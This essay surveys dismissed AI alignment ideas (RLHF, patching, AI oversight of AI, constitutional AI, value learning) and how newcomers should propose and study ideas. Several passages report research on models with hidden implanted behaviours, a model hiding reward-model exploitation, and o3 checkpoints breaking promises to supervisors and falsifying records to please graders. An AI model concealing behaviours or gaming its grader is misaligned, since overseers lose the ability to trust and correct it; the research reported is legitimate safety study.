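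Other critics continued to dismiss RLHF after it was widely used. One answer to the forum question *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* calls it "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning" and points out that, in practice, hired raters think about each task for a few seconds. (Outer alignment means giving the system the right objective.) Another person on the same page credits RLHF with solving 80% of outer alignment and can't understand why the community is so divided. Astral Codex Ten wrote that "RLHF doesn't work very well", citing oddly styled requests that got ChatGPT to say things OpenAI had trained it not to say. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that people cannot give good enough feedback fast enough.

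*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticizes RLHF more carefully. It accepts that the method works pretty well on current models but argues that it probably won't scale to superhuman ones, because people won't be able to supervise them reliably. This criticism is useful to a newcomer because it identifies the point at which the method should stop working. Newcomers can also reach that view without being told off. In *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a self-described junior alignment researcher lists the faults of the method, which they had previously thought a fairly good solution.

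Some critics make an objection that the success of RLHF does not answer, which is that it made chatbots more useful and so drew money into building more powerful AI. If they are right, the method's popularity is part of the harm. One of them thought the launch of ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

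Human ratings are still used in 2026, now alongside other methods. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' training and safety tests, says that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

### Iterating until the problems go away

No particular person proposed finding and fixing a model's failures, since engineers improve most products this way. Developers look for requests that make the model misbehave, train it to respond differently, and keep each failure as a test for later versions. Rerunning the old tests, called regression testing, shows whether a new fix has undone an earlier one.

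Yudkowsky rejected the proposal in 2008. He thought the gap between training and real use was "not an unsolvable problem", but that it could not be patched, because dangerous cases like an AI making microscopic smileys come up only once the AI is powerful enough to make them.

OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the method in use. The company reran jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing, then used its latest automated attackers to search for new ones. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than the previous model, with improvements in everything from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

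This shows that patching works on the problems people can find. Yudkowsky's objection was about problems they can't find, and in the 2003 email he predicted that Hibbard's method would seem to work while the AI was weak. Someone who thinks the method is sound would also expect good results on weaker systems, so those results count only a little against Yudkowsky and don't count in his favor. A critic who uses his argument therefore shouldn't be very confident in it until other evidence separates the two views.

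### Using AI to interpret, criticise and align other AI

Established researchers had been working on versions of this for years before Wentworth heard it from so many newcomers. Christiano wanted to use AI assistants to help people judge work too complicated to check alone. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, was interested in debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The hope was that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Developers also use one model to grade another's answers or search its behaviour for faults.

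Wentworth's dismissal in *Godzilla Strategies* is unusual because he tells the listener not to wait for a reason. He asks the reader to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo, unable to think of any problem that the researchers' plan fails to address. He says the mayor should still refuse, because the intuition against the plan is right even if the mayor can't explain it. He does give reasons later, for example that if one AI helps to build another, any good test for misalignment in the second would already have been useful on the first.

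One commenter objected that using AIs to check each other need not mean having more of them, since the choice may be between two copies of one system and two rival systems. The commenter argued that weaker parties usually do better when the powerful have to compete for their approval, as small states do when several superpowers want their allegiance. Wentworth answered that powerful AIs fighting each other would have little reason to care which one humans favoured.

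He also made an exception for plans that use AIs as research assistants with a human in the loop. He wrote that such a plan still has problems but "is basically not a Godzilla plan". This exception covers much of what laboratories now do.

A recent example resembles one of the newcomers' ideas on his list, training one AI to interpret another's internals. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained copies of a language model to each have a known peculiarity, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single small add-on, the adapter, so that any of the copies would describe its own peculiarity when asked. They also attached the adapter to models with hidden behaviours that it hadn't been trained on.

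The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours that they were trained not to disclose. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success. The adapter also has a high false-positive rate. When a model has no implanted behaviour, the adapter tends to report one from its own training set.

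Another of their tests is closer to what worried Wentworth. Earlier researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours, but never that it aimed to score well with reward models. Shenoy and colleagues could tell this was missing only because they knew what the training had implanted. A developer checking a new model would see 16 true reports and have no sign that the most important one was missing.

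Anthropic used an automated alignment assessment on Claude Mythos 5 and reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Much of the search for such behaviour is automated, while people at the company decide what the results mean for the model's release. Hubinger's view that the newcomers' suggestions are research topics in themselves has held up well. None of this work has yet shown that one AI can verify the alignment of another that people cannot check.

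### Telling it in plain language to be good

*Magical Categories* mocks this proposal through an imagined enthusiast who announces that all you need is "an AI that does what's good!" Yudkowsky argued that simple words like "good" hide most of the work of specifying what they mean. People decide hard cases by drawing on values they have never written down, and he thought written definitions would fail for the same reason as labelled examples.

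Three months after Wentworth's list, researchers at Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that uses a written set of principles in two stages. In the first, the model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, as they use human choices in RLHF. The method keeps the naive proposal's idea that ordinary language can state what developers want, but the text affects behaviour through thousands of training examples rather than relying on the AI to obey an instruction.

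The approach has since become central at Anthropic. The company writes in its system card for Mythos 5 that training after the first stage aimed at behaviour that "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution". OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec.

How far this refutes Yudkowsky depends on what he meant, which people still dispute. If he meant that no amount of labelling or description would get a concept like "good" into a machine, language models are strong evidence against him, because they apply such words to new cases about as sensibly as most people do. But he also made a second argument in *Two draft papers* (2006), in reply to Hibbard's claim that a superintelligent machine would not mistake a smiley for a person. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI isn't handed its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code."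 A system could fully understand what its developers meant and still act on whatever its training had produced.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it was the first of the company's models to criticise the constitution's rule that it must follow hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. This is a mild example of a model understanding an instruction without agreeing with it. Criticising a rule isn't the same as breaking it, and a developer might prefer a model that voices its disagreement. But writing down a rule and getting the model to understand it doesn't settle what the model will do when it disagrees.

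### Inferring values from behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng around 2000. In 2016 Russell and colleagues published a cooperative version in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

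A common form of the method assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. If R(a) is how much a person values the result of action a, the probability that they choose a is proportional to e^(β·R(a)), where β measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. The system searches for the R that best explains many observed choices.

Behaviour depends on β and R only through their product. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly behaves exactly like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. In the extreme case, a person who wants R and pursues it sensibly behaves the same as one who wants the opposite and reliably picks the worst option. No one believes the second explanation, but it fits the data equally well, so the system must get its assumptions about how people make mistakes from a source other than their behaviour.

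Hibbard was optimistic about learning values this way. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute that became MIRI, that people are good at learning what those close to them value, and that machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. Five months later, he retracted his 2001 plan in print. The two positions are compatible, because a machine could learn exactly what satisfies people and then alter them so that less would satisfy them.

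Inverse reinforcement learning is the only one of the five ideas that did not become a main method for training AI assistants, although its proposers were at least as distinguished as those behind the others. The variant that johnswentworth started from was cooperative. RLHF uses part of the idea. When a person has only two options, the formula above gives the same curve that the reward model uses, so RLHF can be seen as a narrow kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the only observed behaviour is picking the better of two answers. Depending on how strict the standard is, the idea could count as a failure or a partial success.

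### Models that learned to please their grader

Several of these dismissals rest on the general objection that a system trained with reinforcement learning may come to pursue the reward rather than what the reward was supposed to stand for. For years people could only argue about this, because a system that pursues the reward and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

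The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. They made two copies of the model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the result as

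grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

A model that follows neither party has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points. They did not simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test and act accordingly.

They applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3 model and trained for capability, with no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively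 little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority.

They also tested honesty, which matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that graders reward honesty and leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

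These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader wants, but the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the invented documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so remembered them more often, but neither explained the increase. They also tested their method on three models, each trained to favour a known party. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership, but the model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

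This also isn't a direct test of RLHF. The grader in the documents was the automated kind that runs unit tests on code, and these checkpoints lacked the safety training that OpenAI's released version of o3 had. A model might learn to please human raters in the same way, but somebody would have to measure that.

The result supports the critics of iteration. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to check, training it out of a bad habit may only teach it what graders check for. Højmark and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Pope and Turner had denied that a system must come to want its reward just because reward shaped it. The early checkpoint fits their view fairly well, and nothing here shows that every kind of training would produce the same result as the late checkpoint. The old objection was right about a tendency, and researchers can now measure its strength in a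 given model.

### How often the dismissals were wrong

Leading laboratories regularly use four of these five ideas. If the critics meant that the ideas would be useless, they were wrong about those four. Wentworth's words leave some room for this reading, since he described newcomers as moving from a bad idea to something "plausibly useful". If he meant that none of the ideas would by itself align a system much more capable than people, nobody has shown that he was wrong about any of them, because success on today's models doesn't establish that they would work on such a system.

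Neither figure is a good estimate of how often critics are wrong in general, since these five ideas are well known partly because most of them succeeded. A mentor would want to know what share of all dismissed ideas proved useful. That share would be 80% if critics had rejected only these five, but 1% if they had rejected 400 and only the same four proved useful. Nobody has kept a count of all dismissed ideas. ARC's contest comes closest, but its published results don't record whether anybody later found a use for the strategies that failed.

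It is also unclear what counts as one idea. "Train an AI to help with aligning AI" can describe anything from a careful experiment to a single sentence in a forum post, and the success of one version doesn't show that a critic was wrong to reject the others. A newcomer who proposed in 2015 to solve alignment by training AI on human feedback would have used much the same words as Christiano, who was proposing a first step and could list its faults. The dismissal "that won't solve alignment" would have been a correct reply to the newcomer, but Christiano's proposal didn't depend on the claim it rejects.

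Hindsight makes this harder to judge fairly, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. After ChatGPT, the people who had dismissed human feedback looked foolish, although many of them had said only that it would fail later, on stronger systems. After Højmark and colleagues' results, the critics of reinforcement learning may look more far-sighted than they were. Yudkowsky's failure stories involved mannequins and smiley faces, and a model that breaks a promise to finish a coding task resembles those only in its general mechanism. In early 2023, Christiano thought the existing arguments could make deception by a trained AI plausible but could not raise anyone's confidence in it from 50% to 90%. That seems a fair description of what the evidence justified at the time.

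These cases are also weak support for being kinder to newcomers, because the successful methods came from people who already had track records in or near the field. Christiano, Irving and the researchers at Anthropic knew the standard objections and went ahead anyway. The histories don't show whether a newcomer with the same idea gave it up after a discouraging reply, since that person would have left very little trace.

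### Productive mistakes

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, gives a different reason for tolerating flawed ideas. He says that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, but that the field is still making progress. He argues that research rarely advances through one clearly correct insight. Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's. Chemists worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several approaches, each only partly right. Shimi takes his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". A conjecture the two men formulated later became the route to a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

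Shimi borrows a way of responding to new proposals from the investor Paul Graham. When Graham hears a startup idea that sounds lame, he asks what large company it might be the first step towards. Microsoft's first product, for example, was a version of the programming language Basic for the Altair, a hobbyist's computer, and it looked like a very small business. Graham tries to answer the question himself, and says he often finds an answer the founders hadn't seen. Shimi does something similar for seven alignment research programmes, saying what he doubts about each and what he thinks the work has contributed anyway. For example, he disagrees with the constraints and every proposed solution in ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, but values how much productive discussion it has caused.

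A mentor could do this without softening the verdict, by saying that a plan fails and also which part of it is worth keeping. That takes more work than giving a standard objection. Shimi's examples were also favourable, since all seven programmes came from researchers who, he says, understood the basic difficulties of alignment. He doesn't claim that a plan by someone who has never heard of those difficulties is as likely to be wrong in a useful way.

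Shimi admits that most new ideas will be garbage, but says that many brilliant ones looked like garbage at first. One commenter, who agreed with much of the post, replied that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too", and asked whether the ideas that turned out well had recognisable features in common at the time, or came from particular kinds of people or places. Unless such a pattern is known, the historical examples show only that an idea can look bad without being worthless.

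The same commenter pointed out that the history of science is a generous standard, because an idea counts as a success if it proved useful for anything. Alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem, perhaps by a deadline (Shimi mentions 5 to 15 years). The commenter also worried that pushing for variety would produce "wacky approaches" from people who had given up careful thinking too early, and admitted to having done this at times. Another commenter noted that some problems have no solution, and that showing this can be as valuable as solving them. Gödel did so when he proved that no consistent formal system can capture all of arithmetic, while others were still trying to build one. Shimi agreed that alignment researchers should look for such proofs as well.

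## Whether to study known failures before proposing anything

The researchers whose mistakes Shimi found productive already knew the basic difficulties of alignment. Newcomers usually don't, and experienced people give them conflicting advice. Some tell them to read about how earlier plans failed before proposing one of their own. Others tell them to write their ideas down before reading changes how they think. A compromise is to propose a plan, read enough to find out what is wrong with it, and then propose another.

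Studying known failures first should keep newcomers from spending months on a plan that somebody refuted years ago, and keep others from having to refute it again. The argument for proposing ideas before reading is that it's supposed to preserve ideas a well-read person wouldn't have. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches among people new to alignment, so the evidence comes from experiments on discussion groups and engineering students, and from a few people's accounts of how they started.

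### Holding off on solutions

Courses tend to put reading first. In a programme run by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, participants don't get to research practice or comparing research agendas until week 8. Arbital's page for people with total solutions recommends a similar order.

Yudkowsky (2007) makes a well-known argument for patience in *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*. He complained that a surprising number of people were sure they knew how to build a general AI but didn't know how to build a program that reads printed letters, which is much easier. He thought this happened because people seldom leave their first answer. In a study he cited, 24 people facing a future choice put an average probability of 66% on the option they thought they would take. If those estimates had been accurate, about eight of them would have taken the other option, but only one did. Yudkowsky concluded that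 someone who can already guess their answer has probably decided, so most of the useful thinking has to happen before an answer comes to mind.

He took the advice from a 1988 textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who credited it to Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. Maier's rule was that nobody in a group should propose a solution until the group had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. In one of his experiments, people played a foreman and three assembly-line workers of differing ability who rotated through three jobs. An efficiency expert had told them that productivity could rise by 20% if they stopped rotating and the ablest worker took the hardest job. Groups without the rule immediately argued about productivity, boredom and the workers' autonomy. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a better arrangement, in which the two abler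 workers swapped jobs with each other and the third kept the easiest one. This raised productivity by 19% and spared the ablest worker the boredom of doing only one job. Dawes often used the rule with his own groups and thought it helped, but he had no objective measure of how well they did.

Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, explains why early proposals do harm. He and a colleague scored each solution discussed in groups of three or four people by subtracting the number of critical comments from the number of supportive ones. Groups adopted the first solution to reach a score of 15 about 85% of the time, whatever its quality. A few talkative supporters could push a solution to that score, and better ideas that came later had little chance. Maier also saw people with a favourite solution stop looking for the best one and start trying to win the argument.

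Maier's experiments tested how a group should discuss a problem when its members already have what they need to solve it, and no participant went away to read. Newcomers to alignment lack some of the necessary knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about whether they should spend a year acquiring it. The results are better evidence that people shouldn't defend a plan in public on the day they think of it.

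Another of Maier's results even favours proposing something early. *The Effect of Procedural Planning and Brainstorming Techniques on Group Performance* (Viney, 1977) describes an experiment in which Maier and L. R. Hoffman asked groups to solve a problem and then find a second solution. The second solution was inventive three and a half to five times as often as the first. Maier thought this was because the dominant member had won with the first solution and then stopped dominating. A person working alone has no dominant colleague, so they may gain less. Still, the first proposal did these groups little harm once they had to produce another.

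A commenter on *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* had just taken a course in TRIZ, a problem-solving technique, and reported similar advice. The teachers said that when solutions come to mind too early, students should write them down without arguing for or against them, use them to examine the problem, and carry on.

The useful amount of delay also depends on the task. In *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness* (1974), Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau had 144 students assemble electrical components in groups of four for 35 minutes. They told some groups to spend the first five minutes planning how to work, told others to start immediately, and gave the rest no instructions. Planning helped when each member had only part of the information about which components to make. When every member had all the information, the groups that started immediately did better.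 Groups with no instructions never discussed how to work and did worst in both cases.

Hackman and colleagues expected planning to help most when the obvious way of doing a task is misleading. Alignment is such a task if the critics are right that simple plans look better than they are. It also resembles the version of the experiment with divided information, because experienced researchers know failures that newcomers don't. Both are reasons to pause before settling on a plan, but the experiment tested only a five-minute pause.

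### Tekofsky's four hypotheses

Shoshannah Tekofsky had a doctorate in modelling how people play video games when *AGI Ruin* persuaded her in 2022 to look into AI safety. After a month of occasional reading, she noticed that the more she learned, the harder it was to think of anything new. None of her early ideas had held up. She expected her later ones to be better but more like everyone else's, since everyone was reading the same material. So she posted the early ones on LessWrong before studying further. She thought posting them was worthwhile even if the chance of inspiring somebody more experienced was below 0.1%.

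She offered four hypotheses:

- **Empathy:** find the trait that makes a few people use absolute power for the good of others, and build it into the AI's reward.
- **Silos:** restrict each AI to particular tasks and hardware, so that it can change the world only by cooperating with other, independent AIs.
- **Kill switch:** build a switch that would destroy both humans and AI after a massive failure.
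- **Human alignment:** work out what humanity as a whole is aligned with, because any formula will be inconsistent as long as humans are.

These ideas were less unusual than one might expect from somebody trying to avoid the field's influence. A commenter pointed out that the empathy idea was close to the work of Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might acquire social instincts. The silos resemble other plans in which AIs keep one another in check, and the kill switch is an off switch combined with a much larger threat.

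The replies were mostly warm. One commenter liked her strategy but thought she had defined corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, too narrowly. They described one alternative, an AI that never gives up reward now for reward later and so has no motive to disable its off switch. They also linked to a discussion for whenever she wanted to "contaminate" her thoughts further. Another commenter asked how confident she was that some people would stay kind with absolute power. The question led Tekofsky to trace her intuitions about power to the Stanford prison experiment, which she believed others had since refuted, and to admit that there might be less evidence than she had assumed.

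Nobody in the comments gave the standard objection to the kill switch, that a capable AI would try to stop anyone from using it, or said what was wrong with the silos. Commenters encouraged her but did not tell her which ideas others had already examined. People were less patient with another commenter, who had posted a video. One person replied that the video addressed none of the arguments for expecting AI to be misaligned, and named the argument to read about first. Another called the person's videos silly and described their interest in AI as recreation.

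Akash interviewed Tekofsky for the Effective Altruism Forum about three months after she began. She had spent a month of that summer in Berkeley, meeting as many people in the field as she could. Somebody had advised her to spend one or two years reading all the existing literature, then add to an existing approach, and only then start on her own ideas. She called this "absolutely backward". She was instead building her own account of the problem from the top down and working out where her reading fitted into it.

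By then Tekofsky could explain several standard failures, such as an AI that behaves well in training and pursues a different goal after release. She was also asking narrower questions, for example whether researchers need to be able to align an AI with any possible goal or only with the goals people would actually give it. So she learned the objections quickly even though she wrote first. But she had unusual advantages, including research training and two people in the field who discussed each idea with her before she posted. Someone who posts alone and gets no replies may learn much less.

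*Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts* gives a little support to Tekofsky's prediction that reading would make her ideas more conventional. Its writer had been learning alignment theory for a couple of months and had heard from many people that writing down naive hypotheses was a good strategy. But most of the hypotheses take sides in existing debates, for instance over interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Comparing two people with different backgrounds can't show that the extra reading made these hypotheses more conventional.

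Familiar terms did make the second newcomer's mistakes easier to correct. One commenter explained that RLHF does not solve outer alignment because an AI can deceive the people who rate it. The newcomer agreed that RLHF wasn't a solution in the limit but thought it might still work well enough. Another commenter pointed out that the post was discussing a theory of how human values form, which is separate from the corresponding theory about AI, and the newcomer changed the text.

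### Reading in order to feel ready

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* warns newcomers not to think of research as "study, then contribute". MIRI wrote it mainly for MIRIx groups, which are outside groups whose basic expenses MIRI helps cover. The guide argues that there will always be more to read and that nobody can say in advance how much is enough, so people who wait until they are qualified may hesitate forever or come to rely too much on authority.

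MIRI suggests that newcomers start by listing things they find confusing or don't know how to do. They then pick the most interesting question, write down everything that might be relevant, and try to turn the vague claims into ones that are definitely true or false. They read papers when a question requires it. Newcomers who can't think of any questions should say "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem" and fill in the details until they get stuck. MIRI tells people who are sure their first five ideas will be wrong to write them down anyway and try to make them work, so they discover what goes wrong. In a conversation, the listener should first help the speaker express an idea, and criticize it only once it is clear.

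This advice from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, is largely compatible with holding off on solutions, though it sounds like the opposite. MIRI's procedure starts from questions and treats a complete solution mainly as a way to find out what one doesn't understand. Neither piece of advice requires a newcomer to finish the literature first.

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) describes how he waited too long. He wanted to be more like Yudkowsky, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who knew a lot about many subjects. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt he owed a debt until he reached their level. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, recommended that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself that it made more sense to read more papers and let his views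 improve naturally. He now calls that a rationalisation, because no one ever feels ready for this exercise.

Turner's reading habits were connected to a fear of criticism. He worried about upvotes and somebody tearing one of his posts apart. If a high-status person's comment confused him, he assumed that he was misreading it. When Pope brought him a new theory of alignment, Turner noticed that he wasn't letting himself believe it might work, because that seemed insufficiently sceptical. He eventually gave it about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to a solution, and he thought that was enough to justify promoting it, even though he would probably look a little silly.

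Turner's account is weak evidence against reading about known failures, because much of what he was catching up on was general mathematics, and he is still proud of having learned a lot of it. It is better evidence that people can use preparation to postpone a harder task. Wentworth's experience suggests that broad preparation is also slow. He estimated that the roughly five years he spent on neighbouring problems saved him three or four years once he moved to alignment. He did not think the faster progress alone justified those five years.

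Tsvibt gives the most detailed defence of alternating between studying failures and proposing ideas, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*. Tsvibt advises newcomers to break about five complete proposals, do other things, come up with one or two of their own, break those, and then break some more from the literature. Tsvibt prefers complete proposals to components because people who work only on components don't learn to spot "shell games", in which a plan seems to remove a difficulty but only moves it elsewhere. Newcomers should also study what others have learned, while deferring to them as little as possible, but should not read much more than that, because no list of the real problems exists.

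Tsvibt also warns people who value a fresh perspective that newcomers often ask "alignment to what?" because it is the easiest assumption to question, and use it to avoid hearing what somebody in the field is trying to tell them. Tekofsky's human alignment hypothesis starts from a similar question, although she plainly wasn't using it to avoid the literature. Tsvibt bases all this advice on about ten years of trying to solve the alignment problem and on mentoring others with unknown success, and says it comes without evidence or justification.

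### Who delivers the objection

Newcomers can learn about known failures by reading or by talking to people. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Radford Neal says that a dismissal is easier to question in a paper than from a mentor. If Neal is right, a mentor could do less damage by giving the newcomer a written objection and asking them to find the mistake in it.

Learning about failures from a paper doesn't remove every danger. GeneSmith, another commenter, worried that once researchers have heard a plausible explanation of why something fails, they are less likely to discover that the explanation is wrong. This could happen just as easily when the explanation comes from a paper. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suspected that it had already happened on a large scale. Many people had trained themselves to imagine how Yudkowsky would criticise their ideas, and Kulveit thought this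 had led them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts and had probably harmed the field on average.

Wentworth had run this kind of exercise with his trainees, using himself and Yudkowsky as the imagined critics. He replied that when he disagreed with a trainee, the trainee sometimes said their model of him had predicted exactly that. So at least one trainee could anticipate his objection without accepting it. This small piece of evidence suggests that a newcomer can learn which objections critics usually raise and decide separately whether those objections are correct.

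How much a newcomer loses by absorbing the field's beliefs depends on how many of those beliefs are correct. A commenter called foodforthought, a senior researcher from another discipline, pointed out that beginners lack both the experts' correct knowledge and their mistaken beliefs. In a rigorous field, most of what experts believe is correct, so ignorance is mainly a handicap. Nobody can say with confidence what proportion is correct in alignment. The commenter suggested pairing outsiders with experts, and admitted to being an outsider who wanted to be invited into such a pairing.

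### What examples do to designers

Tekofsky's worry about contamination has a counterpart in engineering called design fixation. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked senior mechanical engineering students to design objects such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Half of them also saw a picture of an existing design. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, those who saw the picture used its features unusually often on all four problems, even when the features were flawed. *Idea fixation in design* adds that professional engineers in one of the experiments also copied features.

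In 1993, Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher found the same effect in more open-ended tasks. Across three experiments, people invented toys and imaginary creatures, and those who had first seen examples tended to reuse features the examples shared. Telling people to make something very different from the examples did not eliminate the effect.

Unlike these examples, known failures are not presented as designs to imitate. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg published the closest experiment in 2005, with participants who were not expert designers. Some saw a flawed example with a description of its flaws and still tended to copy it, while others, who were told to avoid the flawed elements, copied less. Participants in the 1993 study were told to be different in general, whereas these were told what to leave out, which may be why the instruction worked better. This suggests that a list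 of failed plans is more useful to a newcomer if it identifies the specific step in each plan that a new proposal has to avoid.

In a 2015 meta-analysis of design studies, Ut Na Sio, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan found that designers who saw examples copied from them and explored fewer kinds of idea. But these designers could also produce more novel or better work, particularly when the examples were few and uncommon. A newcomer might therefore do better by studying two or three failures in detail than by surveying the whole field.

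Wentworth thinks newcomers' ideas are mostly alike already. If he is right, fixation matters less because there is less variety to lose, and reading about why a common plan fails may lead people to try another. The experiments also measured copying within a single short session, whereas a researcher who works on a problem for years has many more chances to notice that they have been imitating something.

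### An order that fits the evidence

Taken together, the experiments and accounts favour a short period of writing before any serious reading:

1. Spend an afternoon writing down questions and first ideas, without publishing or defending them.
2. Describe what a solution would have to achieve, and look for the ways each idea falls short.
3. Come up with at least one more idea of a different kind.
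4. Read two or three written failure stories about similar plans, and note the exact step at which each plan breaks.
5. Check whether that step occurs in one's own plan, then repair the plan or drop it.
6. Show the result to other people, and read further when their questions require it.

Writing early preserves the ideas the newcomer would have had alone, which is why Tekofsky did it. Keeping the notes private at first avoids the commitment that Maier saw in people who had argued for a solution, and it takes up no one else's time. The third step is based on Maier's experiment with second solutions. It also helps the newcomer give up the first idea, which Wentworth thinks is much of what newcomers need to learn.

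The weakest part of this order is its timing, because an afternoon is a guess and no experiment shows that a week or a month would be worse. Writing an idea down might also attach a person to it even if nobody else sees it, as Yudkowsky's argument about first answers would suggest. Maier's work with groups could not have shown this, because the members were talking to one another.

The personal accounts come from people who stayed in the field long enough to describe how they began. Turner regrets reading too much, but he finished his doctorate and went on to further research. Useful comparisons would include someone who wrote down a bad plan, never read the objections and left after a year, and someone who read for two years and never proposed anything.

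## When to criticise a new idea

When a newcomer shares an idea, the listener can look for flaws immediately or wait until the newcomer has developed it. Psychologists have studied a similar choice since the 1950s, usually by asking people to think of ideas for 10 to 20 minutes under different rules about criticism. They have found that people who expect to be judged often produce fewer or less creative ideas, but that permission to argue can help a group whose members are cooperating.

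### Osborn's rule

Alex Osborn, a partner at the New York advertising agency BBDO, devised the rules of brainstorming in the late 1940s. Under these rules, group members produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve one another's suggestions, and leave all criticism until later. Curhan (2022), in *Improve Creative Brainstorming with Constructive Criticism*, quotes him as calling creativity "so delicate a flower" that discouragement often nips it in the bud.

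Osborn also claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. For a fair comparison, they pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone and counted duplicates once. The pooled lists had nearly twice as many ideas as the groups' lists. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Mullen, Johnson and Salas also found that people produce more ideas when they work apart.

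These results contradict Osborn's claim about groups, but they don't test his rule against criticism, because the people working alone usually had the same instructions as the groups. A mentor can still use the results by having everyone in a session write down ideas alone before anyone speaks.

### Fear of judgement and waiting one's turn

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why groups do worse. Members might hold back ideas for fear of being judged (evaluation apprehension), leave the work to others, or lose ideas while waiting for someone else to finish speaking (production blocking).

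In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some expected the experimenters to assess each boy separately, and others expected them to pool the ideas of four boys. Groups produced 32 ideas when the boys expected separate assessment and 24 when they expected pooling, so some boys in the pooled groups were probably leaving the work to others. But four boys working alone produced a combined 84 ideas with separate assessment and 65 with pooling. Working alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for only 8%.

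The second experiment tested fear directly. Thirty-six male psychology students each worked alone on two topics. A third believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas for quality and originality. Another third believed that psychology classes would watch a video of them, and the rest had no audience. Students without an audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, while students with either kind of audience averaged about 26. The drop was just as large on safe topics, such as improving television programmes, as on controversial ones, such as reducing the number of guest workers. Students who expected an audience did not report feeling less at ease, so a mentor who asks newcomers whether they are comfortable may not find out whether they are holding ideas back.

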